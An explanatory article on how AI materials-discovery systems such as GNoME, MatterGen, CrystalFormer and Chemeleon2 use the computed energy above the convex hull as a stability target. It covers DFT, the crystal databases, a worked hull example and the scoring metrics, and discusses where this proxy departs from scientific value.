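# Computed stability as a target in AI materials discovery, and where it departs from scientific value

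## Crystals, computed energies and what counts as a discovery

Computed stability is the main test researchers apply when they use artificial intelligence to search for new crystals. A program proposes an arrangement of atoms, a quantum-mechanical calculation gives its energy, and the researchers compare it with the energies of other crystals built from the same elements. If no combination of those crystals has a lower energy, the proposed crystal should not decompose into them, and it remains a candidate. *Generative AI for Crystal Structures* (De Breuck, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of screening, done before any laboratory work, as central to materials discovery today.

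The best-known search is GNoME, a Google DeepMind system. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported that GNoME had found 381,000 new stable crystals. The following spring, the solid-state chemists Cheetham and Seshadri examined samples of the results. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), they called the work an exciting advance but found very little in it that they would count as a discovery. Their criticism mostly concerned what can be inferred from a low computed energy, and judging it requires a few ideas from crystallography and computational physics.

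### Crystal structure, order and disorder

A crystal is a solid whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern in three dimensions. The unit cell is the smallest block that reproduces the whole pattern when repeated. It is a box with three edge lengths and three angles. These six numbers, together with the element and three coordinates of each atom in the box, specify the entire crystal. The positions of the atoms are called sites. A crystal's composition is the ratio of its elements, which in table salt is one sodium to one chlorine.

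Most crystals also have symmetry. A rotation, reflection or shift may carry the pattern exactly onto itself, and the full set of such operations is the crystal's space group (Metni, Ruple and colleagues, 2025, *Generative models for crystalline materials*). There are 230 possible space groups. Sites that an operation carries onto one another are equivalent, and in a fully ordered crystal they must hold the same element, so changing the elements can change the space group. For example, replacing half the sodium in salt with potassium in a fixed pattern lowers the symmetry, because it removes every operation that carried a sodium site onto a site that now holds potassium.

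In an ordered crystal each site holds one element, while in a disordered crystal several elements share a site at random. In ordinary brass, for example, the atoms sit on the same cubic lattice as in pure copper, but zinc atoms replace some of the copper atoms with no fixed pattern. A crystallographer might describe each site as three-quarters copper and one-quarter zinc. *EP-Flow* (2026), which presents a method for predicting disordered structures, notes that such fractions are averages over the whole material. The proportions can vary, and ordinary brass remains a single phase from pure copper up to about 35 per cent zinc by weight. A disordered crystal with a continuous range of compositions is called a solid solution.

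People have worked brass with about three parts copper to one part zinc since Neolithic times. Copper and zinc release energy when they mix, which suggests a tendency to order, but when Müller and Zunger (2001) studied the alloy, nobody had directly observed an ordered version at that ratio. Brass with equal parts of the two metals does order, depending on the temperature. According to the University of Rhode Island's *Order-disorder transition in metallic alloys*, copper fills one half of the sites and zinc the other at absolute zero, while at high temperature every site is equally likely to hold either metal.

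Entropy explains the change. At a temperature T, a crystal settles into the state with the lowest free energy, F = E − TS, where E is the energy and S is the entropy, which grows with the number of ways to arrange the atoms. For an even, random mix of two elements, the entropy is k ln 2 per atom, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 K, the term TS is about 60 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom. A perfectly ordered arrangement must be lower in energy than the random one by about that much to remain stable at that temperature. When the two elements are chemically very similar, ordering can lower the energy by far less than this.

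Disorder is common. *Dis-GEN* (2025) counts 106,970 disordered entries and 122,517 ordered ones in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main record of experimentally reported inorganic crystals. Elements sharing a site account for only part of this disorder. In *SWORD*, Huang, Nong and colleagues (2026) also list sites that are empty in some cells and full in others, and pairs of sites too close together for atoms to occupy both at once.

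### What a DFT calculation gives, and what it omits

Density functional theory (DFT) is the standard quantum-mechanical method for computing a crystal's energy. The input is a unit cell with a definite element on every site. The calculation finds the electron distribution with the lowest total energy for those positions of the nuclei, then uses it to compute the force on each atom. The software then shifts the atoms and reshapes the cell until the forces vanish. Researchers call this step relaxation and take the final energy as the crystal's energy.

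The theory is exact in principle, but no one has a usable exact formula for one ingredient, the energy that arises from the way electrons avoid one another. Physicists use approximations called functionals instead, and the computed energy depends on which one they choose. For GNoME, Merchant and colleagues used PBE, an older functional they describe as a compromise between speed and accuracy. They checked results against r²SCAN, a newer and more accurate functional.

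The larger omission is temperature. A standard DFT energy is for a motionless crystal at absolute zero, so it has no TS term and leaves out the 60 meV in the brass example. The method also cannot take a site that is three-quarters copper as input. Someone first has to build an ordered approximation, a cell in which some sites are copper and others are zinc. Horton, Huck and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated data-driven materials science with the Materials Project*, point out that there is more than one way to do this and that the result may miss how far one element dissolves in another. They still find such approximations useful for explaining average behaviour. A chemist also cannot learn from a low DFT energy which starting powders to mix, or whether the atoms will reach the arrangement before they fall into a different one.

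Physicists have methods for much of this. They can calculate how a crystal vibrates and so estimate its free energy at a given temperature. For disorder, they can fit a simpler energy model to many ordered arrangements (a cluster expansion) or build a cell whose pattern imitates a random one. *Agentic Global Optimization of Site-Disordered Crystalline Materials* (2026) describes both as the traditional approaches. The obstacle is the amount of computation these methods require. Cheetham and Seshadri grant that the tools exist but object that nobody can run them at GNoME's scale.

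Even plain DFT is slow for large cells, because the work rises steeply with the number of electrons. A machine-learned potential is a neural network trained on DFT results. Given the elements and positions of a set of atoms, it estimates their energy and the forces on them far faster than DFT does. Horton and colleagues mention two general-purpose examples, M3GNet and CHGNet, whose developers trained them on the intermediate steps of a decade of DFT relaxations. GNoME used closely related networks that predict only a crystal's total energy. By the end of training, their typical error was 11 meV per atom, measured against DFT, not experiment. Any machine-learned potential omits whatever its training calculations omit. Like DFT, it also needs a definite element at each position, so it does not solve the problem of disorder.

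### The ICSD and the Materials Project

Two databases come up throughout this subject. One mainly contains crystals that people have made and measured, and the other contains crystals whose properties people have computed.

Günter Bergerhoff of the University of Bonn started the ICSD in the late 1970s, and the German information institute FIZ Karlsruhe now produces it. FIZ Karlsruhe's *About ICSD* describes the database as an almost exhaustive collection of the inorganic crystal structures published since 1913. Each entry needs a full composition and set of atomic coordinates. If the original publication has no measured coordinates, the editors may derive them from a known structure type, which is an arrangement that several compounds share. FIZ Karlsruhe's *ICSD News* put the total at 335,032 structures in April 2026.

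A search of the ICSD can mislead about whether a crystal is new. Since 2017 the database has also included theoretical structures from peer-reviewed journals, which made up 35,221 of the 327,833 entries in the October 2025 release. The editors clearly separate these from the experimental structures, but someone searching carelessly could mistake a calculated structure for a synthesized one. A compound missing from the ICSD may also be already known, because the database excludes quasicrystals, thin-film structures and some other classes. Horton and colleagues note that text mining of the literature has found compositions that the ICSD does not record.

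The Materials Project is a free collection of DFT results that began in 2011 at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and has more than 650,000 registered users (Berkeley Lab, 2026). Its staff took many of their starting structures from the ICSD and other experimental databases, and added hypothetical ones, for instance by swapping similar elements into known arrangements. Horton and colleagues reported that it held 178,627 distinct crystal structures. Since then it has added about 117,000 entries from GNoME as of the June 2026 release, according to its *Database Versions* log, and more are to come. Because the Materials Project includes hypothetical structures, a crystal's presence there is not evidence that anyone has made it.

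Researchers test whether a new candidate beats these computed energies, so errors in them affect every later search. In 2023 the project temporarily withdrew all its compounds of ytterbium, a rare-earth metal, because its approximation for the atom's inner electrons gave incorrect energies. In February 2025 it added 1,073 recalculated ytterbium compounds. It has also begun to recompute its whole core collection with r²SCAN, and had done about a quarter by spring 2026.

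### Credible, novel and useful

Cheetham and Seshadri, who have spent decades making new inorganic compounds, propose that a prediction should meet three conditions to have any impact. It should be credible, meaning that an experimenter could make a compound with the proposed structure and composition. It should be novel, meaning more than a trivial extension of known compounds. And there should be some evidence that it is useful.

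The chemists' example of an entry that fails on credibility is GNoME's TbSmF₃₀. It has far more fluorine than the usual rules of valence allow, and its structure contains whole fluorine molecules, some isolated and some linking the metal atoms' surroundings. No known fluoride looks like this, and the chemists think such a compound is highly unlikely to exist at ordinary pressure. Another of their examples, K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂, looks reasonable, but arsenates often share their structures with phosphates, and the matching phosphate, K₃Nd(PO₄)₂, has a virtually identical structure apart from its higher symmetry. A chemist would have guessed the arsenate without a computer. Its formula is still new, and whether it is a trivial one is a matter of judgement, which makes novelty the hardest of the three conditions to turn into a rule.

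The third condition rests on a distinction between a compound and a material. In the usage that Cheetham and Seshadri defend, a compound becomes a material when it shows some function and so has a potential use. By that standard, GNoME's public list of 384,870 stable structures is a list of proposed compounds and contains no new materials. Computational researchers use "material" much more loosely. DeepMind's announcement, by Merchant and Cubuk (2023), was titled *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, and the Materials Project calls every distinct crystal structure in its database a "material", though its staff acknowledge that the word has a broader meaning in materials science. Some of the dispute over GNoME is about this word and would disappear if everyone wrote "compound" instead.

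The three conditions are Cheetham and Seshadri's proposal, but a person who paid for a discovery would expect it to meet each of them. The usefulness condition needs the most care, because a compound may exist for a long time before anyone finds an application for it. Cheetham and Seshadri acknowledge this. In earlier work on advances such as high-temperature superconductors and lithium-ion batteries, they concluded that most breakthroughs came from exploring compounds that chemists already knew. A tenfold larger stock of compounds would therefore be valuable even if nobody had yet found a use for most of them, provided the new compounds were real and different from those already known.

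A single computed energy can hide the differences between several questions about a crystal's credibility. *A Comprehensive Survey of Crystal Structural Prototypes* (2026) recommends that researchers report three findings separately: whether a crystal is stable against decomposition, whether it holds together under small vibrations, and whether there is experimental evidence that anyone has made it or that it persists.

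These searches use computed energy as a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of their actual goal. A search that examines millions of candidates and keeps those with the lowest energies is using energy as a target. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it this way.

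There are good reasons to target computed stability. Merchant and colleagues note that it often goes together with being able to make a crystal in the laboratory, and a DFT calculation takes far fewer resources than an attempt at synthesis. Horton and colleagues, whose database supplies many of the competing crystals, are more cautious. They treat a crystal's energy relative to its competitors as an approximate guide to stability, and say that a good value does not imply that a laboratory can make the compound. Both statements concern only a crystal's credibility. What does a low computed energy establish about whether a crystal is credible, novel and useful?

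## How the energy above the convex hull is calculated

The energy above the convex hull, or energy above hull, measures how far a crystal's energy lies above the lowest energy its atoms could reach by separating into other known crystals. A value of zero means that no such separation would lower the energy.

### From total energy to formation energy

The calculation starts with the total energy of the relaxed crystal. This energy has no meaningful absolute scale, so researchers subtract the energies of the pure elements, each in its most stable form and computed with compatible settings, to get the formation energy. *Phase Diagrams (PDs)*, the Materials Project's guide to its method, uses barium titanate, BaTiO₃, as an example. Researchers subtract the energies of one barium atom, one titanium atom and three oxygen atoms, all in their elemental forms, from the total energy of one formula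 unit. They then divide by five, the number of atoms in the formula, to get the formation energy per atom.

Pure elements have a formation energy of zero by definition. A negative value means the elements release energy when they combine into the compound. Formation energies are often between zero and minus a few electronvolts (eV) per atom.

### The lower envelope

For two elements, A and B, the next step is to plot each crystal as a point. The horizontal axis is the fraction of atoms that are B, from 0 for pure A to 1 for pure B, and the vertical axis is the formation energy per atom. Where several crystals share a composition, only the one with the lowest energy can be stable.

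When two crystals sit side by side as separate grains, the energy of the mixture is the average of their energies, weighted by the number of atoms in each. Every mixture of the two therefore lies on the straight line between their points. The convex hull is the shape a string would take if it were fixed at pure A and pure B and pulled tight underneath all the points. Crystals on the hull are stable against splitting into others. For a crystal above the hull, the energy above hull is the vertical distance down to the hull, and the crystal is predicted to decompose into the two crystals at the ends of the segment directly below it.

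With three elements, the composition takes up two axes and the segments become triangles. With four, they become tetrahedra, as Oses, Gossett and colleagues (2018) explain in *AFLOW-CHULL*, which describes a program for building hulls. Drawings are of little help by then, but the same idea works as a formula for any number of elements. Liu, Kazeev and colleagues (2026), in *Crys-JEPA*, write it as a minimisation over mixtures:

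E_hull(x) = minimum of Σ λⱼEⱼ, where Σ λⱼxⱼ = x, Σ λⱼ = 1 and every λⱼ ≥ 0

energy above hull = E − E_hull(x)

Here x is the candidate's composition, given as the fraction of its atoms belonging to each element, and E is its formation energy per atom. Each reference phase j, one of the known or computed crystals from which researchers build the hull, has composition xⱼ and formation energy per atom Eⱼ, and λⱼ is the share of the mixture's atoms in that phase. The constraints require the mixture to contain the same elements in the same proportions as the candidate, with no negative amounts. If the candidate is one of the reference phases, its energy above the hull cannot be negative.

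This problem is linear, so standard software solves it quickly. The solution also includes the best values of λⱼ, which *Climbing the ladder* (2025), a search for new copper-lead compounds, uses to identify the decomposition products. Because the candidate and the mixture contain the same atoms, the elemental energies subtracted earlier cancel out. Liu and colleagues show that total energies per atom therefore give the same distance.

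### A worked example

Suppose a proposed crystal, A₃B, has a formation energy of −0.20 eV per atom. If chemists know of no other compound of A and B, the only alternative is a mixture of the pure elements, which has a formation energy of zero. A₃B has a lower energy than the mixture, so it is on the hull.

Then someone computes AB and finds −0.50 eV per atom. A₃B could now separate into pure A and AB, with half of the atoms in each. That mixture has an energy of −0.25 eV per atom, so A₃B lies 50 meV per atom above it. Later someone computes a third compound, A₂B, and finds −0.40 eV per atom. A mixture with a quarter of the atoms in pure A and three quarters in A₂B has an energy of −0.30 eV per atom, which puts A₃B 100 meV per atom above the hull.

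| Other phases known | Best competing mixture | Energy of the mixture (eV per atom) | A₃B's energy above hull (meV per atom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3A + B | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, AB | 2A + AB | −0.25 | 50 |
| A, B, AB, A₂B | A + A₂B | −0.30 | 100 |

Energy above hull depends on both the crystal and the competing phases it is compared with. Adding phases to the reference set can change the value even when the crystal and its computed energy stay the same. A reported value therefore needs a date, because databases such as the Materials Project keep growing.

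An, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis*, examined VBr₅, a vanadium bromide that an automated computational search had reported as stable. It is on the hull when compared only with the vanadium bromides in the Materials Project. When An and colleagues added other vanadium bromides proposed by the same search, two of them joined the hull and VBr₅ rose to 29 meV per atom above it. A VBr₃ structure that the Materials Project lists as stable rose from zero to 122 meV per atom. The phases that displaced VBr₅ and VBr₃ were themselves computer predictions, so the new result for VBr₅ depends on the accuracy of their calculated energies.

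An and colleagues rebuilt the hulls for 603 distinct compounds from the same search, all reported as stable, using a fuller set of competing phases. Only 298 were still within 1 meV per atom of the hull.

Adding a reference phase can lower the hull or leave it unchanged, but not raise it. If the energies are correct, the computed distance is therefore a lower bound on the distance that a complete list of phases would give, and missing phases can only make a candidate look more stable than it is. The effect is worst on a sparse hull, one built from few reference phases, where a low energy above the hull is weak evidence of stability.

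Oses and colleagues require at least 200 computed structures before they trust a hull for two elements, though they note that even this many cannot guarantee that every stable structure is included. Combinations of four elements are much harder to cover. In *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies*, Bartel, Trewartha and colleagues (2020) count about 1.6 million ways to choose four elements from the roughly 80 that are technologically relevant. The ICSD has only about a fifth as many entries, so most of these combinations have no recorded four-element compound. A candidate in one of those combinations competes only with simpler compounds made from some of its elements.

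### Why formation energy is a worse guide

A₃B's formation energy stayed at −0.20 eV per atom throughout the example, so someone who looked only at that number would have called the crystal promising at every stage. A negative formation energy shows that a compound will not separate into its pure elements, but the elements are rarely the most stable alternative. For barium titanate, the relevant alternatives are other oxides, such as barium oxide and titanium dioxide, rather than elemental barium, titanium and oxygen.

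Bartel, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *The role of decomposition reactions in assessing first-principles predictions of solid stability*, worked out the competing reaction for 56,791 compounds in the Materials Project. The simple case, in which a compound competes only with pure elements, applied to just 3 per cent of them. Another 63 per cent competed only with other compounds, and 34 per cent competed with a mixture of elements and compounds.

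A complicated compound must also be compared with more than the simplest compounds of its elements. Among four-element compounds, 91 per cent had at least one competitor containing three or more elements. The 2018 team found that comparing four garnets, which are silicate minerals, with simple oxides alone overstated their stability by an average of 69 meV per atom.

Judging stability by the sign of the formation energy therefore often gives the wrong answer. In Bartel's *Review of computational approaches to predict the thermodynamic stability of inorganic solids*, 46,582 of 85,014 compositions from the Materials Project, about 55 per cent, have a negative formation energy but lie above the hull. The size of the formation energy is no better a guide. In Oses and colleagues' data, the palladium-platinum compound PdPt is on the hull with a formation energy of only −36 meV per atom, while A₃B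 in the invented example is above it at −200 meV per atom.

The two quantities also differ greatly in scale. Across those 85,014 compositions, Bartel, Trewartha and colleagues found that the formation energy averaged −1.42 eV per atom, with a typical spread of 0.95 eV, while the distance from the hull averaged 0.06 eV, with a spread of 0.12 eV. Apart from compounds with no known rivals, they found effectively no linear correlation between the two. The distance is a small difference between large numbers. An error of 50 meV is less than 4 per cent of the average formation energy but nearly as large as the average distance from the hull, so it can easily make an unstable compound appear stable. Bartel and colleagues add that about 100 meV per atom can separate a compound that is easy to make from one that is unlikely ever to be made.

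One study tested six machine-learning models that predict formation energy from a chemical formula alone. Most of them were about as close to DFT as DFT is to experiment. But when the researchers built hulls from the predicted energies, five of the six models correctly classified only 58 to 65 per cent of compounds as stable or unstable. Calling every compound unstable would have been right for 60 per cent. DFT predicts stability better than its errors in formation energy would suggest, because those errors partly cancel between similar compounds.

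### Decomposition enthalpy

Energy above hull has a blind spot of its own: every stable compound scores exactly zero. A compound that only just reaches the hull looks the same as one far below all its rivals. To tell them apart, researchers use the decomposition enthalpy, which is also known as the decomposition energy. (Energy and enthalpy are the same thing at zero pressure.)

For a compound above the hull, the decomposition enthalpy equals the energy above the hull. For a compound on the hull, researchers rebuild the hull without it and measure how far below the new hull it lies. The decomposition enthalpy is then negative, and a more negative value means a more stable compound.

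In the example, with all three compounds known, AB and A₂B both have an energy above hull of zero. Without AB, the lowest-energy mixture at its composition is A₂B and pure B, at −0.30 eV per atom. AB is 200 meV per atom lower, so its decomposition enthalpy is −200 meV per atom. Without A₂B, the lowest-energy mixture at its composition is A and AB, at about −0.33 eV per atom. A₂B is only 67 meV per atom lower. If the calculation had underestimated A₂B's energy by more than that, and the other energies were right, A₂B would not be stable.

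The decomposition enthalpy can also change when the energy above the hull does not. Before A₂B was discovered, AB's margin was 367 meV, measured against a mixture of A₃B and B. The discovery reduced the margin to 200 meV, but AB stayed on the hull, with an energy above it of zero. The earlier calculation uses A₃B even though it is unstable, because it would be on the hull if AB did not exist.

This makes the decomposition enthalpy useful for choosing which predictions to try first. An and colleagues combined it with the number of known competing phases, reasoning that a large margin is stronger evidence of stability where chemists have already searched thoroughly for such phases. After further tests reduced their list to 109 compounds, they used the combined score to pick the 25 best targets for synthesis.

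### What the number leaves out

The usual hull is calculated for zero pressure and, like the DFT energies it is built from, for absolute zero. This is often a reasonable approximation for ordered solids at room temperature, because Bartel, Weimer and colleagues found that heat and vibration changed formation enthalpies by only about 7 meV per atom on average. Temperature has a larger effect in a furnace. Bartel's review gives figures for aluminium oxide, whose formation energy goes from about −3.4 eV per atom at absolute zero to about −2.8 at 1,000 K when entropy is included. Much of that shift cancels when all the competing phases are solids, but not when a reaction releases a gas, so an oxide that is stable at low temperature may give off oxygen when heated. The usual hull also omits the entropy of disordered crystals.

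The hull construction can also account for temperature, pressure and solid solutions. Dullemond and Young (2026), in *Computing phase diagrams using a convex hull algorithm*, apply it to rocks and magma at high temperature. They replace energy with Gibbs free energy, which includes entropy and pressure, and represent a solid solution as a dense row of points along its range of compositions. Large searches don't do the same because free energies take too much computation.

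A crystal on the hull can also be unstable against small displacements of its atoms. Relaxation stops when the forces on the atoms vanish, and they can vanish at an unstable balance point, like a pencil standing on its tip. An and colleagues used a machine-learned potential to check the vibrations of their 298 surviving compounds at absolute zero and found 111 unstable in this way. Some of these may still be stable when warm, since 86 kept their structure through a simulated nanosecond at elevated temperature.

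A compound's distance from the hull gives the energy that its decomposition would release, but not the kinetics, or how fast it would decompose. Diamond has a higher energy than graphite at ordinary pressure, yet it lasts indefinitely. Chemists have made thousands of compounds that lie above the computed hull. Even a compound on the hull may be very hard to make, because the calculation does not cover how to synthesize it. The calculation also does not cover whether the compound conducts electricity, absorbs light or has any other useful property.

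### Why researchers adopted it anyway

The method is appealing largely because researchers can reuse energies that others have already calculated. Bartel points out that a hull for strontium, iron, molybdenum and oxygen could involve more than 100 known compounds. If a database already holds their energies, calculated with compatible settings, a researcher needs to calculate only the new candidate's energy. A large search still takes a lot of computing time. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2023), in *Matbench Discovery*, report that DFT takes up to 45 per cent of the computing time on Archer2, a British national supercomputer, which is why so many groups want to use machine-learned potentials for the first round of screening.

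The energy above the hull also has the same units and meaning for an alloy of two metals and an oxide of five elements, so researchers can rank very different candidates on one scale. They can also use it to compare computer models. Riebesell and colleagues built a benchmark in which every model has to predict which crystals fall below a hull made from one fixed release of the Materials Project. According to Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics*, a potential released in March 2025 matches the DFT classification against that hull for 97.7 per cent of the crystals.

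The energy above the hull also has a physical meaning, since it is the energy driving a specific reaction with named products. A large positive value is a reason to doubt that a compound will form or last. Riebesell and colleagues argue that the energy above the hull is the main term in a crystal's stability under ordinary conditions and, despite its omissions, the best available compromise between signal and data.

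Screening materials by energy above the hull requires a cutoff, which the calculation doesn't supply. Bartel, Weimer and colleagues found that researchers commonly keep everything below a limit between 20 and 200 meV per atom, depending on their priorities. An and colleagues allowed less than 1 meV, while Liu and colleagues count a crystal as stable below 100 meV. Under the 100 meV limit, A₃B would have passed when AB was the only competing compound and failed once someone had computed A₂B.

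## How GNoME and later systems aim at low energy

Researchers can apply a cutoff on the energy above hull at different points in a search. GNoME applied it to candidates that a program had already proposed. MatterGen, a Microsoft system, learned to propose crystals from examples that met the cutoff. Several newer systems use the energy as a reward, so that training changes the program to produce crystals that score better.

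### GNoME: propose, filter, check and retrain

GNoME's search began with crystals from the 2021 versions of the Materials Project and the Open Quantum Materials Database, another large collection of DFT results. Merchant and colleagues produced candidates either by modifying known structures or by starting from a chemical formula alone.

Perovskites, a common family of oxides, show how partial replacement works. Their formula can be written A₂B₂O₆, where A and B are metals. Replacing all of B with another metal gives another simple perovskite, but replacing half of it gives a double perovskite, A₂BB′O₆, which no full replacement can produce. The team introduced partial replacements and used the crystal's symmetry to limit the number of variants. About 232,000 of the 381,000 stable crystals in the final list trace back to a partial replacement.

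The program chose the new element using statistics on which ions replace one another in known crystals. The team changed the calculation so that it no longer penalised rare swaps, and accepted only compositions missing from both databases. This produced more than a billion candidates, far too many to evaluate with DFT.

Ten neural networks then filtered the candidates. A newly modified crystal usually has a cell of the wrong size, so the networks estimated its energy at 20 volumes, from 80 to 120 per cent of the original. The program kept the lowest value, took the median across the networks, and compared that with the energies of competing phases. A candidate passed if it was within 50 meV per atom of being stable. The team allowed this margin because relaxation had not yet lowered the candidate's energy. If several candidates had the same composition, only the one with the lowest predicted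 energy went on to DFT.

The team then used DFT to relax the crystal and calculate its energy, which they added to the networks' training data whether or not the crystal was stable. A stable crystal also became a starting point for further replacements. The team repeated the cycle six times.

For candidates that began as formulas, a network estimated stability from the formula alone. If the estimate was within 50 meV per atom of stability, the program generated 100 random arrangements of the atoms and tried to relax each one. Many of these calculations failed. The team had also loosened the usual rules for balancing charges, because strict rules exclude real compounds such as Li₁₅Si₄. The looser rules may have let through oddities such as TbSmF₃₀.

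Over the six rounds, the networks' typical error fell from 21 to 11 meV per atom. The hit rate is the share of candidates the networks predicted to be stable that DFT also found to be stable against the known crystals, so it measures how well the networks predict DFT results. It rose from under 6 per cent to over 80 per cent for modified structures, and from under 3 per cent to 33 per cent for formulas. In earlier searches it was about 1 per cent.

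### Why there are two totals

GNoME's search found 2.2 million structures that were stable when compared with earlier databases. But those structures also compete with one another, as A₃B did with AB and A₂B in the worked example. When Merchant and colleagues added them all to the hull, only 381,000 were on it, or about one in six. Crystals from the same search had displaced the other 1.8 million. In DeepMind's announcement, Merchant and Cubuk presented the discovery as 2.2 million new crystals, "including 380,000 stable materials".

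The new hull held 421,000 crystals, including the older ones that remained on it. GNoME's structures had displaced at least 5,000 crystals previously listed as stable, and Merchant and colleagues expect later discoveries to displace some of GNoME's.

To check their results, the GNoME researchers searched the ICSD in January 2023 for experimental structures matching GNoME's and found 736, of which 184 were new since the project began. They also recalculated part of the list with r²SCAN, and 84 per cent of the compounds of two or three elements remained stable.

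GNoME produces candidate materials through replacement rules and random placement of atoms, then filters them using energies estimated by its networks. It is often grouped with generative AI, but its networks don't propose structures. Metni and colleagues distinguish programs that produce candidates and then evaluate them from generative models, which learn patterns from data and propose suitable structures directly.

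### MatterGen: learning from crystals near the hull

MatterGen is a diffusion model that learns to turn noise into crystals. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was trained. Training corrupts a known crystal in small steps, blanking out the atoms' identities, shifting their positions until they are spread evenly at random, and moving the cell towards a cube of average density. A neural network learns to reverse these steps. To generate a new crystal, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly.

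Computed stability enters through the choice of training examples. The training set contained 607,683 structures from the Materials Project and Alexandria, a larger DFT database, with at most 20 atoms per cell. All were less than 100 meV per atom above the hull, according to *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Materials Design* (Cao and Wang, 2026), which used the same rule for its own training set. The basic training makes no further use of the energy, so it treats a crystal 5 meV above the hull the same as one 95 meV above it.

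Zeni and colleagues used DFT to relax 1,024 crystals generated by MatterGen. Against a hull built from 850,384 structures, 75 per cent were within 100 meV per atom, but only 3 per cent were below the hull. Against the smaller Materials Project hull, the figures were 78 and 13 per cent. The choice of hull changed the share of crystals below it by a factor of about four, while hardly affecting the share within 100 meV per atom.

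The performance of a generator trained this way also depends on what its databases contain. *Diffusion–Model–Driven Discovery of Ferroelectrics for Photocurrent Applications*, which describes a search using MatterGen, reports that diffusion models work well for oxides and nitrides, which the databases cover densely, but much worse for carbides and for compounds rich in rare-earth elements. It also reports that the models become unreliable above 20 atoms per cell.

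Researchers can steer MatterGen towards a property by adding small trainable modules and training it further on labelled crystals. Zeni and colleagues did this with 605,000 labels for magnetic density, 42,000 for band gap (which governs how a crystal conducts electricity and absorbs light) and 5,000 for stiffness. They made one compound, TaCr₂O₆, which came from a run aimed at stiffness and turned out to be disordered.

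The energy above hull can be one of these properties. To explore particular combinations of elements, the team set MatterGen to generate crystals with a target energy above hull of zero. With five elements, MatterGen found more structures on the hull from 10,240 samples than element replacement did from about 70,000 or random search from 600,000. With three or four elements, replacement did as well or better.

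### SUN and mSUN

A generator that copied its training set would produce many stable crystals and discover nothing. Researchers therefore usually judge generators by a combined score, SUN, which stands for stable, unique and novel:

SUN = (number of generated crystals that are stable, unique and novel) ÷ (number generated)

Under the strict definition, a crystal is stable if its energy above hull is zero or less. This energy is negative when a new crystal lies below the existing hull. A crystal is unique if it does not duplicate another in the same batch, and novel if it matches nothing in a chosen database. The mSUN score also counts metastable crystals, usually those up to 100 meV per atom above the hull.

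Researchers do not define SUN consistently. Zeni and colleagues count crystals up to 100 meV per atom as stable, so their SUN is close to what Park and Walsh (2025) call mSUN in *Guiding Generative Models to Uncover Diverse and Novel Crystals via Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces the generator Chemeleon2. Betala, Gleason and colleagues (2025), in *LEMAT-GENBENCH*, reserve SUN for crystals at zero or below and score those between zero and 100 meV separately, so the two scores must be added to compare their results with those of the other two papers.

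| Where used | Name of score | Energy above hull allowed (meV per atom) | Source of the energies | Novel means absent from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | SUN | up to 100 | DFT, after relaxation | about 968,000 ordered and disordered crystals |
| CrystalFormer | SUN | below 100 | one machine-learned potential | its training set |
| Chemeleon2 | mSUN | below 100 | a machine-learned potential, without relaxation | its training set |
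| LeMat-GenBench | SUN | 0 or below | average of three potentials | about 5 million computed crystals |
| LeMat-GenBench | mSUN | above 0, up to 100 | average of three potentials | about 5 million computed crystals |

### Rewarding a generator for low energy

In reinforcement learning, the generator produces a batch of crystals, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator to make highly rewarded crystals more likely. DFT is too slow to score every batch, so the energies usually come from a machine-learned potential.

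The most direct example is CrystalFormer, a model that writes out a crystal as a sequence: its space group, then the site, element and coordinates of each distinct atom, then the dimensions of the cell. Cao and Wang first trained it on crystals close to the hull, then rewarded it for low energy. If d(x) is the energy above hull of crystal x, the reward is

r(x) = −d(x)

and training maximises the average, over generated crystals, of

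r(x) − τ ln [p(x) / p₀(x)]

Here p₀(x) is the probability that the original generator produces x, and p(x) is the probability after adjustment. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the original generator, and τ sets its strength. The best possible solution is

p(x) = p₀(x) exp(−d(x)/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Cao and Wang set τ to 0.1. With energies in eV per atom, a crystal 100 meV lower than another is favoured by a factor of about 2.7, and one 300 meV lower by a factor of about 20. A smaller τ would favour low energies more strongly.

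After this training, the share of crystals within 100 meV per atom of the hull rose from 44.7 to 73.4 per cent. Relaxing the original generator's crystals raised it only to 57.8 per cent, because relaxation shifts the atoms slightly, while training with the reward also changes which elements and sites the generator chooses. The SUN score rose much less, from 15.3 to 21.6 per cent. These figures imply that the share of stable crystals that were also unique and novel fell from about 34 to 29 per cent, which would be expected if the reward includes stability but not novelty. The same potential, Orb, supplied both the reward and the energies for these scores.

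Park and Walsh gave Chemeleon2 a broader reward. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026), which reuses their published code, lists its weights:

r = r_creativity + r_energy + 0.1 r_structure + r_composition

The creativity term rewards crystals that are unique and novel, and the last two reward variety in structure and composition. Park and Walsh included variety because without it the generator collapsed onto nearly identical compositions. The program rescales each term to run from 0 to 1 within a batch, then compares each crystal's total with those of others that have the same number of atoms:

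advantage = (r − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes the generator more likely to produce crystals with a positive advantage. Each crystal is compared with the others in its batch, so even a poor batch contains some that the algorithm favours. According to the 2026 paper, the energy term accounts for only about 30 per cent of what the generator can learn from these comparisons, so training pushes Chemeleon2 towards low energy less strongly than it pushes CrystalFormer.

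Chemeleon2's mSUN rose from 15.9 to 61.3 per cent, compared with 41.0 per cent for MatterGen in the same test. The share of metastable crystals rose from 51.2 to 72.1 per cent, while uniqueness fell from 99.4 to 88.7 per cent. Park and Walsh compared their potential with DFT on 1,000 structures and reported errors below 100 meV per atom for metastable crystals. This limit is reassuring about gross mistakes, but it is as wide as the metastable range itself.

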